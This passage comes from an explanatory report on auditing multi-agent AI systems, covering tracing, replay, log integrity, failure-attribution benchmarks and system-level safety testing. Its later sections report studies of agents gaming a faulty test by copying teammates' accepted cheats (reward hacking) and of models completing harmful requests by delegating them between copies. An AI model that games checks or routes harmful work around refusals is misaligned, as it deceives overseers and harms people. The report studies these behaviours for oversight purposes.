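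*Recorded replay* avoids some of this. The inspector feeds saved outputs back into the system in place of most components and runs only the component under test. In the Hartley case, they could give subagent B the same instruction and the same amendment 50 times and count how often it reports 60 days, then do the same with another model. The search tool's current state doesn't matter, and no real email or payment goes out a second time. (Playing back *every* saved output reproduces the run perfectly, but this is only a way of reading the log.)

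Replay stops working when the component under test does something it didn't do in the recorded run. If the replacement model searches for "Hartley amendment", the recording contains no result for that search. The inspector must then use the live tool, which may have changed, or invent a result. Replay can show how often a model misreads the amendment now, but not whether it does so for the same reason as before.

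Sentry, which sells tracing tools, gives an example of these limits in *Debugging our AI search assistant with agent tracing*. Its engineers can often diagnose a failed test on their own computers with simulated tool results, but not when the fault depends on particular data, the model version or an infrastructure failure. In one case, the assistant found no events when users searched by a numerical field they had defined themselves. The trace contained the assistant's instructions, which listed these fields without the surrounding syntax that Sentry's search language needs. The engineers reproduced the fault in a new test and fixed it. To do this, they needed the text of the instructions, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

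Some questions about a run can be answered from much less than its full text. Prasad's team tested the capacity of Salesforce's system, but not its answers, by replaying 30 days of traffic logs with more uneven gaps between requests. The 95th-percentile response time stayed within twice its usual level in 98% of the periods measured.

### What it costs to keep records

Agents produce longer traces than ordinary software, and Snowflake reports that teams often save money by keeping only a sample of them or dropping some of the data. Snowflake warns that this leaves gaps. It has an interest in the problem because it sells storage for this data, but the warning is sound. If the decision to keep a trace is made at the start of a request, nobody can yet tell whether the answer will be wrong. If three companies each kept a random 10% of their own spans, they would have all the parts of only one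 trace in a thousand. They can avoid this by passing the decision along with the trace ID.

The text takes up little space. Salesforce's platform processed 136 billion tokens in March 2026, or roughly 544 gigabytes at about four bytes per token, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Services that index the data for quick searching cost more than a disk, but the cost of storage alone is a weak reason for a company of that size to discard the text of disputed runs.

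Labour may be a bigger expense. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding tracing to each new framework, the ready-made code on which developers build agents, takes substantial engineering time. The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work. Even adding up token counts takes work when components come from different companies. Holloran (2026) warns in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that token counts don't mean the same thing everywhere, so developers must convert them before trusting a cost figure. For example, one count may include text that the provider had already stored from an earlier call, while another lists it separately.

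Privacy is a stronger reason to leave text out. Messages can contain medical details, passwords or customers' names, and a trace collects in one place what was spread across several components. A deployer can limit who reads the trace. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a system in which only people with approved roles can see full requests, while others can still work with totals. Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because the orchestrator's instructions, which an inspector most needs to see, are also what a competitor would most like to copy.

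### Whether the record is complete and true

A trace can lack spans for things the agent did. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, tracing is off until a developer turns it on. By default, if the agent can't reach the store for its trace data, it keeps running, discards the data and reports no error. It sends spans every five seconds, so if the program stops abruptly, the spans from the last few seconds can be lost, and those may be the ones an inspector most wants. The spans also identify only the account that called Anthropic, unless the developer adds the identity of the person the agent was working for.

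Spans can also differ from what the models received. OpenTelemetry lets developers add a program that edits messages before the system records them. This is useful for removing names and passwords, but a deployer could also use it to remove an embarrassing instruction.

The company under inspection often keeps the log. Until November 2026, Anthropic held the record of what each agent did in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents for customers. A self-hosted version, now in private beta, stores the session history in the customer's database, according to Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026). Customers who use this version can investigate Anthropic's model without relying on Anthropic's copy of the log, but a regulator investigating one of those customers now has to rely on a log the customer keeps.

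A company can make later changes detectable by chaining its records. A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. For record number n, the company calculates

h_n = H(h_(n−1), r_n),

where r_n is the record, h_(n−1) is the previous code and H is the hash function. If it gives the latest code to an outsider every hour, it can't alter an old record without changing every code after it, including those the outsider already holds. This protects the record only from the moment the company makes it. A false entry gets a valid code, and an event that nobody recorded gets none.

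Composite systems have an advantage here because the sender and recipient of every inter-agent message can each keep a copy. If different organisations hold the copies, anyone falsifying the message has to change both. Snowflake's gateway, through which a company can send its model and tool calls, allows a similar comparison. It records each call as it passes and can combine that record with the calling program's own trace. If the program's trace omits a call that went through the gateway, the mismatch is visible, but a call that bypasses the gateway appears only if the program reports it.

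## Finding the component that caused a failure

Even with a complete record of a run, an inspector may not be able to identify one component as the cause of a wrong answer. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how much the company pays per mile for driving to a client. The search component returns last year's policy, which set the rate at 40 cents. A writer model copies that figure into its answer. A checker is supposed to compare every figure with the current policy, but it passes this one. The current rate is 45 cents, so the employee claims too little.

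Repairing either the search or the checker would have prevented this error. The writer worked correctly with the document it received. An inspector could blame the component that failed first or the last one that could have stopped the error, while a manager with a small budget might only ask which is cheaper to repair.

If a single model had answered "40 cents" from memory, investigators would not have had to work out how much each component contributed to the error, but they also could not have tested a repair on just one component.

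### The earliest-error rule

Researchers call this task *failure attribution*, and they usually define the cause by a rule from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now imagine replacing the mistaken action of agent i at step t with a correct one, while everything before it stays the same. If τ(i, t) is the resulting run, the mistake is a *decisive error* when

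Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the mileage example, the search at step 1 and the checker at step 3 both made decisive errors, so the search counts as the cause.

When there are several errors, the rule always picks the earliest, which may not be the worst or the easiest to fix. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They blame a later component if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to. Under their rule, the checker is responsible for the wrong mileage rate, so different benchmarks can score the same diagnosis differently.

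It is also unclear what should happen to the later steps after an error is corrected. Suppose the assistant has no checker and the writer also names the wrong claim form. Zhang and colleagues assume that once the search error is corrected, the later steps will be correct too, so the search error is decisive. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the rule so that the system runs again from the corrected step. If the writer then repeats its mistake, the answer is still wrong. Correcting only the form doesn't help either, because the rate is still out of date. Neither error is decisive under this version of the rule, so the failure has no cause.

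### Simulated repairs on an image captioner

The problem is older than teams of language models. Engineers had methods for diagnosing machines whose parts either work or don't, but a learned component is often partly right. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied the problem in a system that writes captions for images. A visual detector lists scored words for what it finds in the image. A small statistical language model, which never receives the image, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then picks the caption that best fits the image.

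One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. All three components contributed to the error, and the researchers could not tell from the outputs how much each one did.

They simulated repairs instead. Paid online workers corrected one component's output by hand, and the researchers fed the corrected version back into the system and ran the remaining components. Other workers' ratings showed whether the final captions had improved. The workers stood in for a better component that nobody had built yet. On 1,000 images, the share of satisfactory captions changed as follows:

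| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. Even a perfect reranker would not fix every caption, since for 19.2% of the images most workers found no good caption among its top ten.

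Some repairs made captions worse. In an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed that word, the language model, which treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, produced a caption about a person. Overall, correcting only the objects in the detector's lists raised satisfaction to 69.1%, but correcting the activities as well lowered it to 68.0%. An inspector who finds a wrong output therefore can't assume that correcting it will improve the result.

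The full set of corrections cost $1,850. The method requires components whose inputs and outputs a person can read and replace. It probably overstates what an engineer can achieve, because careful human corrections are better than most real repairs. It also measures which repair helps most on average, which may not be the repair that would have fixed a particular failure.

### The MAST taxonomy

Another approach is to classify how these systems fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy called MAST from runs in which several language models worked together. Six experts examined 150 runs, whose logs averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on the work. They identified 14 types of failure, which they grouped into faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents and weak checking of results.

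The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 model label 1,642 runs from seven popular frameworks, which failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The most common design faults were repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising that the task was finished (12.4%) and not following the task's requirements (11.8%). These systems used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the frequencies have probably changed, but the types of fault may still be useful as a checklist.

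To test whether different people would apply the labels in the same way, the researchers used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Three experts reached κ = 0.88 after several rounds of discussing their differences and revising the definitions. The o1 labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, but κ was only 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The model also missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked.

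People can agree on how to label a failure without establishing what caused it. In one MAST example, an agent that operated a phone did not tell its supervisor what format usernames had to take, and the supervisor did not ask. The logins kept failing. The failure is labeled "information withholding", but either agent could have prevented it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely happened in the same run. They point out that the MAST researchers found verification failures in many successful runs.

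Cemri's team has better causal evidence for one fault, because they tested a fix. In ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, one agent sometimes ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final word raised the success rate by 9.4%.

MAST also fits some composite systems better than others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), it is based on runs of systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its own private history, some of the failures in MAST can't occur, such as a reset of the shared conversation. Other failures can occur that MAST doesn't include, such as agents never discovering that another agent has a useful ability.

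### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the cause of a failure by reading the log. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts needed about 84 hours in total to label the responsible agent and the decisive step, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels and settled these through discussion.

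GPT-4o then tried three ways of reading each log: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. These are the average scores over automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the right answer to the task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
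| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's summary lists 53.5% accuracy at finding the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% at finding the step as results of "the best method", but these scores come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o find the agent, but it did worse than random guessing at finding the step. When it read one step at a time, it barely beat random guessing on the step. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

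The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In the hand-built system, all three attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as the experts had. Attributions that are often wrong can therefore still help a team decide which agent to improve, but an inspector investigating one harmful answer needs the attribution for that answer to be right.

Part of the difficulty came from incomplete logs. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs. TraceElephant has 220 failures with full inputs, outputs and settings. When a program that could search the record received only the outputs, it found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the full record, it found the agent in 66% and the step in 30%. This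 comparison is more useful than one between the two benchmarks, which use different failures and different rules for blame. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) also keeps the run and the correct label fixed and changes only the evidence the model receives.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes building traceability into the way agents generate text, so that an inspector could still work out which agent was responsible if the log has been lost. A provider would have to set this up before the failure happened.

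### High scores that prove little

Newer methods do better on these benchmarks. *ReCast* runs a log through a language model and uses the model's internal numbers for each step, rather than prompting it for a judgment. A second, smaller network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, then ranks the steps by how likely each is to have caused the failure. *ReCast* scored highest at identifying the responsible step on four benchmarks, and beat the strongest earlier method by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When. An inspector can use it without access to the internals of the models that failed.

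A high score can also come from a shortcut. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always picks the last step as the cause, without using the log. The rule was right 67 to 96% of the time in their tests, but it did barely better than chance on failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step. Several published methods still clearly beat such rules on other data.

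They also found that many failures have no decisive step. Their corpus consists of runs in which an agent served simulated airline or shop customers. In most failures, the agent stopped before finishing the job, and no action had made success impossible. Replay could verify a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), with a rate of about 2% for the shop and nearly 40% for the airline. For the rest, the researchers labelled the point at which the agent gave up, which is near the end of the run. Each run had one agent, so single-agent systems have this problem too, but a missing action is harder to assign when several components could have taken it.

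A researcher can avoid disputed labels by inserting an error into a run that worked. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, does this, but the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one text-game agent's runs, no reasoning appeared after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. A method could learn that pattern and be useless on a natural failure.

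### Testing a suspected cause by running it again

Investigators can also correct the suspected fault and check whether the system then succeeds. *DoVer* (2025) does this for teams of language models. It forms a hypothesis about the failure, edits a plan or a message at a saved point in the run and lets the system continue from there. The system must therefore be able to save its state and resume. Adding that ability to the systems the researchers used took considerable engineering, and they expect more difficulty with an orchestrator they can't see inside.

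A successful rerun doesn't prove that the correction worked. Suppose a system fails on a task 30% of the time. If an engineer changes something irrelevant after a failure and tries again, the system will succeed 70% of the time anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo. They restore the run to the moment before the suspected mistake, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action. The score is

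(successes with the correction)/5 − (successes with the original action)/5.

The tasks were simulated office work for an online shop, such as paying refunds or recalling products. Thirteen recent models each diagnosed the same 62 failures. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). As a placebo, restarting from a random step without correcting anything led to success 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, those successes could have been attributed to the diagnosis. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

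In one failure, an agent processed a customer's late-delivery refunds but sent a missing or incomplete email. The models disagreed about where it had gone wrong:

| Correction | Models proposing it | Success with correction | Success with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: rewrite the email | 9 | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
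| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: change a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Two corrections, nine steps apart, each helped, just as fixing either the search or the checker would have helped in the mileage example. A benchmark with one correct label would have marked one of them wrong. Across all 62 failures, GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models preferred, but it ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

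Each run had a single agent, so these results don't measure how well a model divides blame between components, though the same test would work on any component that the inspector can restore and correct. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures that rarely went away on a second try, which tends to exclude intermittent faults, and these are often harder to find. Diagnoses can also vary between attempts; GPT-6 Luna chose the same step only 74% of the time when it diagnosed the same failures twice.

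Rerunning the system helped less in TraceElephant, where a program that could do so named the right step in 33.3% of cases, compared with 30.3% for one that only read the record. However, the benchmark measures agreement with the experts' labels, so a different correction that would also have worked earns no credit.

When faults interact, testing them one at a time isn't enough. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times, measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts and uses Shapley values to divide responsibility between steps. A repair's Shapley value is the improvement it adds, averaged over every possible order of repairs. In the mileage example, repairing either the search or the checker fixes the answer and the other repair then adds nothing, so each gets half the responsibility. In the version with a wrong rate and a wrong form, the answer is fixed only after both repairs,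 and each again gets half. Because the shares are the same whether the system needs one repair or two, an inspector also needs to look at the result of each combination of repairs. So far the method has been validated only on synthetic cases.

A restored run may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. Copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. The final scores were the same throughout, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

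That experiment did not involve a language model, and it is unclear how much such differences affect one. It still makes sense for the inspector to rerun the original without changes before testing a correction, and to measure how closely the rerun matches. If the model runs on another company's servers, an exact match may be impossible, and the inspector then has to compare many reruns.

### How far to rely on the 150 incidents

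Paul and Nandy's taxonomy of 150 incident reports covers a wider range of components than MAST. It has 23 types of failure in five groups: retrieval (38 incidents), generation (31), tools (29), orchestration (28) and the connections between components (24). In one case, a tool returned a badly formatted reply, and the orchestrator kept retrying all weekend at a cost of $2,400.

The counts are poor evidence of how often each component is at fault. Apart from the third that are anonymous, the incidents come from 12 open-source projects and mostly involve two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The collection also includes only incidents with a documented cause. This excludes failures that nobody could explain, so the collection can't show how often attribution fails.

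The groups also depend on how the researchers assign blame. Paul and Nandy sort failures by where they began, but the largest type under "generation" is a model inventing things after receiving irrelevant documents. They acknowledge that poor retrieval often causes such failures. The earliest-error rule would move many of those 12 incidents to retrieval, making that group considerably larger.

A documented cause can also be wrong. The explanation of one incident depends on a difference between two numbers that computers store as the same number, so running the code would have ruled out the explanation as written.

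Paul and Nandy also tested safeguards by injecting faults into a six-component system. Systems with at least three of the safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for those with basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy concede that this comparison is weak, because many companies already use standard retries, and that one test system can't represent larger ones. The taxonomy is a reasonable list of places to look for a fault, but an inspector shouldn't use its percentages to decide which component probably caused a failure.

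### When the provider struggles to find the fault

Even a provider that can read its system's logs, change components and rerun the system may need weeks to find a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The earliest was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. This was an accidental silent substitution, since customers got a different configuration from the one they had requested. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.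 Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers began to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. At about the same time, Anthropic changed the code that chooses each token and removed a workaround from December 2024, because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding an older bug that sometimes discarded the most likely token, so, as with the captioner, a repair in one place exposed a fault in another.

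The three bugs affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a test of 100 independent requests has a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request, but one weaker answer in a hundred looks like ordinary variation. The token bug was even harder to find because it could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

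Only the routing error depended on having several groups of servers. The other two could have occurred in a service with one model and one type of server, so failures in a single-model service can also be hard to diagnose. But all three occurred together, and the engineers had to separate their effects before they could explain any of them. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix across all platforms two weeks later.

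The second case, in spring 2026, involved changes around models that had not themselves changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, to shorten waits | 4 March | 7 April | Less thorough answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour |
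| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Poorer code |

Nolan (2026) reported the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, published by Fortune on 14 April. By then, Anthropic had undone the first two changes but had not yet made the third. It published its explanation nine days later. Because each change affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a general decline in the model.

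The separation between model and product did help Anthropic quickly confirm that its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected, which narrowed the search to the software around them.

Anthropic's staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of a bug in Claude Code. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude worked with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The change that caused the bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff.

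The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the standing instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Removing lines is the same method as correcting one component and rerunning the system, and it worked because Anthropic could edit the instructions while keeping the model fixed.

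Anthropic also gave the faulty code from March to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Users could not see that code or how the standing instructions affected the tests, but Anthropic says those who sent in specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults.

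## Testing the whole system and not only its parts

An investigation of a failure starts from an answer already known to be wrong, while testers try to find wrong answers before users do. They test a single model by sending it questions and scoring the replies. In a composite system, they can also test each component separately. Simple counting shows why a provider would be mistaken to approve the whole system just because every component passed.

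### Two fair filters, one unfair system

Suppose an employer screens job applicants with two filters, one that scores CVs and one that scores a written test, and interviews only people who pass both. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B. Each filter passes half of each group, so an auditor who tests either filter alone finds that it treats the groups equally.

| Applicants | Pass the CV filter | Pass the test filter | Get an interview |
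|---|---|---|---|
| First half of A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second half of A | No | No | No |
| First half of B | Yes | No | No |
| Second half of B | No | Yes | No |

The employer interviews 50% of group A and nobody from group B. If it interviewed everyone who passed *either* filter, it would interview 50% of A and all of B, reversing the bias. The result depends on which people each filter admits and how the system combines the two decisions, and testing one filter's pass rates doesn't measure either of these.

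If two filters admit shares p and q of a group, the share that passes both is at least p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. That range is 0 to 50% when each filter admits 50%, but only 96 to 98% when each admits 98%. Testing the filters separately is therefore least informative when they reject many people.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved general results of this kind in *Fairness Under Composition*. They mostly define fairness as giving similar chances to any two people who are similar for the purpose of a decision. In their main example, a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser compete for one space on a web page. Suppose the job advertiser bids half the time for each of two equally qualified people. The household goods advertiser bids 80% of the time for the first person and 20% for the second, and wins every tie. The first person then sees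 the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 10%, and the second with probability 40%, even though each advertiser may be acting fairly by the standards of its own task.

Using one filter twice can also produce unequal pass rates for groups that pass at the same rate on a single try. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing, while half of group A is certain to pass and the other half has a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%. If the system lets everyone try twice, 93.75% of B pass at least once, but only 87.5% of A.

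Unfair components can also form a fair system. Suppose one filter admits all of group A and half of group B, and another admits half of A and all of B. A system that requires people to pass both filters admits half of each group. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of the components alone cannot safely show whether a system is fair.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools but, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. If auditors tested the two filters separately, both would pass.

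The same problem affects safety. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. It also treats the whole system as one bigger agent, so testing the system is in principle the same kind of problem as testing a single agent.

### Agents that copied a teammate's cheat

These proofs show what can happen, but not how often it does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measures how AI agents behave when they can see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running six commercial models, and fixed each experiment's design in writing beforehand.

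Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by having its code return the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file of their teammates' latest code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

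That comparison alone could mislead, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid also ran an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. Adding one accepted cheat to a file that had none raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

The 44% is surprising because Luna rarely cheated alone. Much of it is probably due to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, even with no teammate's code to copy. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated. A component test can therefore miss the problem by omitting either the teammates or one line of the system's instructions.

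In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but this did not fully stop cheating from spreading. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, 59 still cheated. The reviewer would have scored almost perfectly if tested alone.

Other results were more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39% and 32%.

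Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the numbers don't measure how often this happens in real products. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real case in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. It notes that the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly the exploits spread.

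Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour. That is true when the file is empty, but many of these experiments tested one agent at a time with a file that Vaid had prepared. Testing a single agent can reveal the weakness if the tester knows what that agent will receive from the others, and learning this requires running the whole system or reading its logs.

### When the structure made things worse, better or no different

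*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful requests, such as writing a program to scan computers for later attacks. Each model worked alone and then as a pair of copies. In the pair, the first copy received the request and could delegate it to the second, which saw only the first copy's instruction. The table gives the share of requests that the researchers counted as fully carried out.

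| Model | Alone | In a pair |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

Ying and colleagues attribute the increases to delegation itself, but their design doesn't fully support this. Only the pairs worked under added pressure, such as a deadline. Without it, the DeepSeek pair's figure fell to 46.9%. The measure also counts any delegated instruction that the second copy completed, even if the first copy had already removed the harmful part. GPT-5 passed on a clearly harmful instruction in only 2% of tasks, so much of its 36.7% may have been harmless work. Without the pressure, DeepSeek passed on harmful instructions in 28.6% of tasks, about as often as it carried out harmful requests when working alone.

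Claude's result was the opposite, despite the pressure. The first copy refused 71% of the requests outright, compared with 59% when Claude worked alone. Testing Claude alone would have overstated how dangerous this system was.

The largest of these experiments, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), scored 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models answering directly were safe 75.9% of the time. On average, safety barely changed when a model worked in a loop with simple tools (75.1%) or when a second copy criticised its draft (75.0%), but it fell to 68.6% when the model split each question among several workers and combined their answers.

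Gringras decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 percentage points would count as equivalence, and the first two arrangements met that standard. The study had enough data to rule out a larger difference, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference.

The averages still hid large effects. Adding the critic cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose text contained the answer, while slightly improving it on ambiguous questions. When workers shared the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher, so an average over all models would be of little use to a company that runs only one of them.

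A smaller study, *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), compared health advice from one agent with advice from several. None of four judges found a significant difference in medical safety in this study, also. One AI judge counted critical failures in 18 of 120 answers from the single agent and 16 of 120 from the team. If the answers are treated as independent, these counts are compatible with a failure rate for the team anywhere from about 10 percentage points lower than the single agent's to 7 points higher. The absence of a significant effect is not evidence that two systems are equivalent, as *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) warns about its own results.

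Safety can also depend on the ordinary software around a model. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 pairings of a model with the program that runs it as an agent. Even the model with the best safety score acted unsafely, and how often it did so depended on the program. A composite system can be safer than its parts, less safe or about the same, so an auditor has to test the configuration that people use.

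### How to audit a system step by step

Before the test begins, the auditor needs the provider to list the models and their versions, the standing instructions, the filters, the routing rules and the tools, and to keep them unchanged until it ends. If the provider can't freeze the live service, it can set up a copy, and the auditor can send the same questions to both to check that they match. Even a careful tester can end up testing the wrong model. Gringras found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 2,000 sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro, and had to exclude all the answers, which left no Gemini results for that test.

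The auditor then samples the routes that users' requests actually take. If w_r is the share of requests that take route r and f_r is the failure rate on that route, the failure rate for the whole system is

F = Σ w_r · f_r.

Suppose a strong model handles 90% of requests and fails on 1% of them, while a fallback handles the other 10% and fails on 8%. The system's failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. An auditor who tested only the strong model would report 1%, and one who averaged the two models' rates equally would report 4.5%. The rate for each route matters too, because a user whose requests always trigger the fallback would see about 8% of them fail.

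To test the whole system, the auditor needs the provider to disclose how often each route occurs and to allow requests to be forced down a chosen route. Otherwise, the auditor may have to send thousands of questions through ordinary accounts before rare routes occur. Some testing through ordinary accounts is worthwhile anyway, in case the provider treats an auditor's requests differently. Where the terms of service forbid probing, as Sakana's do, the auditor also needs permission.

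The next step is to test the system end to end. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in a controlled environment, set up as they will run in practice, and letting them interact over many rounds, because some failures take time to develop and spread. The provider has to supply that environment, with simulated accounts and tools so that a test doesn't send a real payment. The auditor should score what the tools did as well as the final text. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* recommends recording separately which messages arrive, which permissions the system grants, what the agents propose and what the tools carry out.

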